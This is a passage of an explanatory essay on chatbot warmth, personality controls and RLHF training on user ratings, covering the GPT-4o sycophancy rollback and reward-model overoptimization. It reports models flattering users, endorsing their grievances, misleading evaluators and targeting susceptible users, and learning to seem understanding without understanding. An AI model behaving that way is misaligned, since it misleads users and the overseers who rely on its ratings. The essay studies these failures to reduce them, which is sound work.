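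Researchers can also learn what people want by letting them choose. In Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *From Fixed to Flexible*, 60 people used eight sliders to set a chatbot's personality. The sliders covered traits such as decency, engagement, vibrancy and serviceability (roughly, how useful and obliging the chatbot is). Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and could change one slider after each exchange.

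In the conversation about the deadline, 47 percent of participants ended with a lively, supportive chatbot that was high on most of the desirable traits. Another 38 percent chose a calm one that was low on nearly everything except serviceability, even though the scenario described somebody who was overwhelmed, anxious and losing sleep. Any single level of warmth would have disappointed one of these groups.

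Participants agreed more about engagement, decency and serviceability. These were among the four traits they most often called noticeable or relevant in every conversation, and they adjusted engagement and decency least. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend guaranteeing all three by default. This supports a courteous and attentive default, but not necessarily an affectionate one. One participant described raising decency as a change from "borderline rude" to "respectful", and two others preferred a rougher, more honest manner because it seemed more like a friend's.

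Participants trusted this chatbot 0.28 points more than they had said they trusted automated systems in general, but the study had no comparison group with a fixed personality, so it can't show that sliders make a chatbot seem more responsive. Participants may simply have liked a capable chatbot. A quarter noticed little effect from moving the sliders, and several asked for ready-made personalities to start from.

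### What developers state and offer

Developers' published aims include both warmth and resistance to flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version, which called for the "empathetic" and "engaging" manner that Ibrahim and colleagues quote, also said that an assistant shouldn't say yes to everything like a sycophant and could politely push back when a request went against the user's interests. A 2024 description of Claude's character includes Anthropic's wish for a "warm relationship" with users. These aims are compatible, but publishing them doesn't guarantee that a model will meet them. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattery.

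OpenAI also lets users adjust the tone themselves. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that they can set warmth to More, Default or Less, and adjust enthusiasm, emojis and formatting separately. Separate controls are useful because someone may want a kind assistant that doesn't use exclamation marks. The company says the controls change the model's style, not its capabilities.

OpenAI's own example, two replies to a request for job interview tips, suggests that style and content are not easy to separate. The warmer reply begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The less warm reply is plainer but contains more advice. It recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the logistics. OpenAI says the Less setting keeps replies just as long and complete,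 and it would be sensible to require the same of the More setting. But two short examples don't show that the setting usually removes content.

ChatGPT also has ready-made personalities, which OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* describes mostly by their behaviour. Friendly reflects the user's thoughts back, points out trade-offs and may ask a clarifying question. Efficient gives the answer first. OpenAI doesn't apply the chosen personality to everything, so somebody who picks Friendly and asks for Python code should get ordinary code. The style therefore depends on the task, but not on what the user feels.

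The sample replies also show how little a label reveals about how a personality will respond. One user writes that somebody read their message an hour ago, and asks whether they are overthinking it. Default, which OpenAI calls "clear and neutral", first tells the user that it is totally normal to spiral a bit. Friendly, which has the warmer description, answers the question sooner, beginning with "Probably" and then reassuring the user.

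Memory systems are not yet good at learning the right tone without any settings. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions, with preferences about things like tone, emotional engagement and how much explanation they wanted. Systems that searched past conversations chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but applied preferences where they didn't belong.

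About a third of these preferences (18 of 56) differed between the user's work and personal life, so a single warmth setting would be a compromise even for one person. The simulated users were based on television characters, and real people may state their preferences more clearly or care less about them. Still, the results support giving users an explicit control they can easily change, including during a conversation.

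### The case for a warm default

Many users will probably never open a settings menu, so the default matters more than the options. There is clear demand for warmth. OpenAI announced its warmth setting in December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2 at the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes the setting as an attempt to fix GPT-5's often-criticized lack of warmth. We can't tell from complaints how many users felt this way, but they do show that a default can be too cold as well as too effusive.

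Experiments also support making warmth the default, most directly Telari and colleagues' comparison of a warm chatbot with an unmodified one. Someone who writes to an assistant after a bereavement may not say that they want comfort, and they shouldn't have to find a menu to get it. A cold reply could hurt them much more than an unnecessary kind phrase would annoy someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

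A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Let *p* be the share of messages for which the user would welcome comfort, *g* the benefit of offering it then, and *c* the cost of offering it when the user doesn't want it. Compared with never offering comfort, always offering it is worth

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Participants in *SENSE-7* considered empathy relevant to 46 percent of replies. If *p* is 0.46, always offering comfort is worthwhile as long as *c* is less than about 0.85 times *g*. So constant warmth could be reasonable even if most messages don't call for it.

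An assistant that offers comfort selectively may do better still. Suppose it offers comfort in a share *h* of the cases where the user would welcome it, and mistakenly in a share *f* of the others. Its value is

*phg* − (1 − *p*)*fc*

With invented values of 0.8 for *h* and 0.1 for *f*, selective comfort beats constant comfort whenever *c* is more than about 0.19 times *g*. If the assistant recognizes only half of the people who want comfort, the threshold rises to about 0.47 times *g*. GPT-4o-mini's reaction to the selective prompt therefore matters, because a model that withholds comfort from people who need it can be worse than one that comforts everyone.

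The best default therefore depends on the product and on how well the model recognises which users want comfort. On a companion service or a bereavement charity's website, *p* is high and missing somebody's distress is serious, so a developer should accept a good deal of unneeded comfort. In a coding tool, *p* is low and the user may see the same phrase fifty times a day. For a general assistant, the evidence supports a courteous, friendly tone throughout, with explicit comfort for people who seem to want it. When the model can't tell, it can answer the question and add one kind sentence about what the user said.

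## Training on users' ratings of warmth

Training on people's ratings may already have taught an assistant to be warm to everybody, so it can stay that way even when a developer writes a careful prompt.

### From ratings to a reward

Developers usually train on ratings with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, or score a single reply, for example with a thumbs-up. The assistant produces far more replies in training than people could rate, so developers use the ratings to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a new reply. The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

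For comparisons, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 0.2 gives 55 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable under this formula. Each reply gets a single score, which doesn't record whether people chose the reply for its advice or its tone.

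Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × *r*)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats *β* as optimization pressure, since a larger *β* pushes the model harder towards high-scoring replies. A developer can apply similar pressure without retraining by having the model write several replies to each message and sending the user the one that scores highest.

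Strong training pressure can make a model habitually use a phrase that raters only slightly prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens 20 percent of its replies with "I'm really glad you reached out", and that people who compare two otherwise equal replies choose the one with this opening 55 percent of the time. The opening then adds 0.2 to a reply's score from the reward model. With *β* = 10, the trained model would use it in 65 percent of replies, and with *β* = 20, in 93 percent. The raters mildly liked the phrase when they saw it once, but none of them experienced getting it in nearly every reply.

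A reward model also tends to average the preferences of people who want different things. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites theoretical work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that this happens when the data don't show which type of user gave each rating. When people could set a chatbot's personality with sliders, large groups chose nearly opposite styles, so an assistant with the average style might suit neither group.

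If the model can tell what kind of person it is talking to, training on user feedback could have a worse effect, teaching it to target the most susceptible users. Williams and colleagues found this in 2025, and *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* reports a similar result from its own training set-up.

### When more warmth stops helping

Ratings of warmth can be a fair guide to users' satisfaction until a developer trains a model to maximize them. In this invented example, warmth *d* runs from 0 to 1, and users' true satisfaction is

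satisfaction = 50 + 40*d* − 40*d*²

Satisfaction peaks at 60 when *d* = 0.5, and at full warmth it is back to 50. The developer doesn't know this. She has ratings only for plain replies (*d* = 0) and fairly warm ones (*d* = 0.4), which average 50 and 59.6. The simplest reward model that fits both is a straight line, 50 + 24*d*:

| Warmth (*d*) | True satisfaction | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
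| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| 0.4 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 74 |

Training towards the highest prediction takes the assistant to *d* = 1, where the reward model predicts a gain of 24 points but users are no more satisfied than with plain replies. Testing the reward model beforehand on replies similar to the rated ones would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions are never wrong by more than 1.6 points between *d* = 0 and *d* = 0.4. Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line, but they can also go wrong on replies unlike any that people have rated.

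The developer could correct this by collecting new ratings as the assistant gets warmer, since a single average taken at *d* = 1 would be 50 instead of 74. But this works only if the ratings measure satisfaction. Suppose people at first overrate warmth by 20*d* points. Their ratings would then follow 50 + 60*d* − 40*d*², which peaks at *d* = 0.75, where true satisfaction is 57.5. The loss is smaller, but the developer could never detect it by collecting more ratings of the same kind. A four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to expect this sort of error. They conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking models.

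Training can also damage qualities that the reward doesn't measure. When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning centred on empathy, their models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about what they treated as true.

### Agreement that raters overlook

Users can't reward or punish behaviour they don't notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no system prompt, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for nine behaviours. The researchers combined these scores into three measures of how far a reply soothed the user, reframed the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorsed the user's account of what happened and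 who was to blame.

These are the differences from the default replies, in standard deviations:

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

So a model can comfort people more without agreeing with them more. In the friend role, the extra endorsement came mostly from accepting the user's interpretation of events, not from more emotional language, which probably makes it harder to spot. An instruction that only asked for a warm tone might have a different effect from one that assigned a role such as friend or therapist.

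The researchers then asked 94 American adults to judge the three replies to one post without knowing which persona had written each. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the default replies 2.73 for helpfulness, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. These ratings did not differ reliably. Participants also looked for the nine behaviours. A majority of these lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60 percent) that two clinically trained annotators had both identified, compared with 86 percent for soothing.

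The 60 percent is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The experts didn't agree very well with each other about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect), and the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as closely (0.41). Some of the endorsement that lay raters missed may therefore be a matter of opinion. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since a person whose boss really did treat them unfairly may need to hear that.

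The helpfulness ratings matter more for training. A reward model fitted to them would do little to penalize or encourage endorsement. But the friend's replies scored about 0.1 points higher than the therapist's, and if that slight preference is real, strong optimization could turn it into a large difference in behaviour.

### Liking the reply but choosing a person

Ratings also don't measure whether people wanted comfort from a machine. In the first three studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and picked a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI". They then read and rated a reply that actually came from that source.

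In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they would like a person or an AI to respond to each. Several hours later they received replies to up to two of them. The table shows how far AI replies led human ones on seven-point scales:

| Study | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined situations, 152 adults | 57.1% | 0.89 (both combined) | |
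| 2: imagined situations, 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3: imagined situations, better human replies, 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4: people's own situations, 148 adults | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, a pattern that Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

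The preference was modest, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants mostly chose AI. People rated only the replies they had asked for, and they may have chosen AI when they expected it to do well, which would raise its ratings. They also chose before reading anything, so many may dislike the idea of AI, however well it writes. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available, a situation these studies didn't include.

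The finding means that a high rating for a caring reply doesn't show developers that the user wanted care from an assistant. The user with the Friday deadline might rate the generic warm reply as very empathetic and still prefer sympathy from a friend and edits from the assistant.

Participants in all four studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and replies that seemed more effortful also seemed more empathetic. This counts against an argument suggested by accommodation theory, that warm assistants get little credit because their kindness takes no visible effort. Wenger and colleagues point out that participants may have answered as if the AI were human. Still, people seem to give a carefully written reply some credit for effort even when they know a machine wrote it.

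### Readers and live users

Chi and colleagues' raters judged replies to somebody else, so their ratings may not show how recipients would react. Li and colleagues cite what looks like a clear example of this problem in the background to their benchmark on interaction preferences. They write that in a 2018 study of a health-advice chatbot, people who read a dialogue found the chatbot more caring when it opened with a sentence of sympathy, but the sentence made no reliable difference on average among people who used the live chatbot.

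The contrast in the original study is less sharp. Liu and Sundar (2018), in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*, had 158 people read a dialogue about a sensitive personal problem and another 88 talk to a working chatbot. Overall, they concluded that people favoured sympathy and empathy over unemotional advice. Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers* describes four versions of the live chatbot. One gave only advice, while the others added sympathy ("I am sorry to hear that") or one of two kinds of empathy. The university reports similar effects in the two experiments.

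Both summaries could be accurate, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. People who doubted that machines could have feelings liked the caring sentences, apparently taking them as courtesies, while people who thought machines might have feelings reacted badly. The live experiment was also small, with about 22 people for each version. A difference would have to be large, about 0.85 standard deviations, for a simple comparison of two groups that size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The lack of a main effect therefore doesn't establish that live users react differently from readers.

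In another study that Li and colleagues cite, Chattaraman and colleagues (2019) gave a shopping assistant for older adults a more sociable style, with small talk and encouragement. The style made no difference on average, but people who were good with the internet felt more listened to, while those who weren't felt more overloaded. A reward based on the average rating would not reflect the harm to the second group.

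*The Illusion of Empathy* (2024) provides better evidence that general ratings can miss perceived empathy. People rated their conversations with chatbots slightly higher overall than conversations with humans, yet found the chatbots less empathetic. Onlookers might have noticed this too, because automatic measures of empathy also scored the chatbots lower. By contrast, readers in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues found AI replies more compassionate than human ones. But those readers judged single replies, not whole conversations, so the conflict doesn't show whether readers or users are the better judges.

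### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

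OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

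The ratings were only part of OpenAI's explanation, which it calls an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful, since they usually mean that something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the behaviour that had got worse. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

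OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI didn't publish the new weightings in these statements, so outsiders can't tell how much users' ratings still influence training.

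OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That may often be right, but people in the four-week trial grew more attached to their models even as they enjoyed the warmer ones less. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that companies will be tempted to favour versions that keep users over versions that help them, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to revenue. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the post isn't evidence of what OpenAI does. OpenAI says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

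*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested whether people reward flattery, using three collections of human preferences, and found a weaker pattern than the case of GPT-4o might suggest. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using ratings, but also to watch how strong optimization affects this small average preference.

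### Changing the reward

Developers could ask users to rate separately whether the assistant understood them and whether it was friendly. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes that a single reward mixes dissatisfaction with wrong content and dissatisfaction with social discomfort. If so, the model learns much the same thing when a user marks down a wrong answer as when a user marks down an unwelcome correction. The proposal is theoretical, but separate scores would at least let developers treat the two ratings differently, for example by rewarding friendliness only up to a moderate level. In the invented example, a cap at *d* = 0.5 would have prevented the loss.

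People's answers to the two questions would still overlap. Participants in the four-week trial thought warmer models remembered more, even when the models had no memory, so a friendly tone would probably raise scores for understanding too. More specific questions might help, such as "Did the reply miss anything that mattered?" But Chi and colleagues asked their raters specifically about endorsement, and the raters still overlooked much of it.

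It would also help to collect ratings from the people who received the replies, after they have used the assistant for a while. They know whether a reply fitted their situation, and by then they will have noticed any repetition. Ratings of first replies can also miss other problems. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over longer conversations, 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply.

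A rating given at the end of a month doesn't show which replies led to it, so it may be more useful for choosing between versions of a model than for training on individual replies. Recipients may also rate replies more highly for agreeing with them. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply. It would be sensible to have recipients judge whether the reply fitted and somebody else judge whether the assistant should have agreed.

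A developer could check contingency without raters by running the swap test on the warm sentences in each reply and giving credit only to those that a model could match to the right message. "I'm really glad you reached out" would get no credit. But the assistant might then start mentioning details from the message, such as the recital, in every sentence.

Developers could also penalize unearned agreement, such as accepting a false claim or taking the user's side without good reason. Chi and colleagues suggest checking each reply for strong endorsement and adding another perspective where appropriate. Language models might be able to do this, since the two that scored the replies agreed fairly well with the experts' average on endorsement (0.63 and 0.65), but they may miss the same problems as the models they check.

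A penalty could easily make the assistant cold. *FIGS* used 390 scenarios in which a model might wrongly give in to the user and 110 in which the user deserved validation. A system prompt that stressed facts made every model less sycophantic, but the models also failed more often to validate users who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect on two of the four assistants. *FIGS* tested prompts rather than training penalties, but a penalty might well have the same effect, so a developer who adds one should also reward validation when it is warranted.

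A developer would also need to decide how much validation is normal. One of the benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) provides a baseline by scoring both human and model replies on whether they validate the user, avoid direct guidance and accept the user's premise. Without such a baseline, a developer might penalize an assistant for validating users only as much as most people do.

### Learning to seem understanding

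Even a reward based directly on perceived responsiveness may teach a model to make users feel understood without understanding them. The model could paraphrase fluently, mention a few details and say how clearly it sees the problem, while getting the user's deadline wrong. A 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, cited in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, showed that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Even between people, feeling understood is only modestly related to being understood.

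The consequences can be serious. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize models for users' well-being, describes reports of users whose beliefs became increasingly detached from reality. According to family members who read the conversations, these users took ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the assistant was confirming their beliefs. Some of these users may well have rated the assistant very highly for understanding.

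Developers who train on warmth ratings should also measure whether the assistant understood the user. They could have it list the user's goal, constraints and deadline before it answers, and ask the user to mark each item right or wrong. They could also count how often users have to repeat or correct something. Some outcomes are easy to check later, such as whether the user sent her report on time and whether she had to redo the assistant's cuts.

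Another useful measure is how often people accept a wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up elsewhere, but they still agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Ratings of how warm or understanding it seemed would not have revealed this.

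Well-being is closer to what people ultimately want from an assistant, but it would make a poor training signal on its own because it changes slowly and depends on many things besides a chatbot. In the four-week trial, a warmer model made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, so a reward based on well-being would have been mostly noise. Well-being makes more sense as a check on a finished model, particularly one for people in distress.

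Developers should keep some measures out of the reward. If users feel better understood as training goes on, but the assistant makes just as many mistakes about their goals and deadlines, it has probably learned to seem more understanding. This comparison is informative only while the count of mistakes is used just as a test. If developers train on that count, or repeatedly choose whichever version scores best on it, the assistant may learn to do well on it without understanding anyone better.
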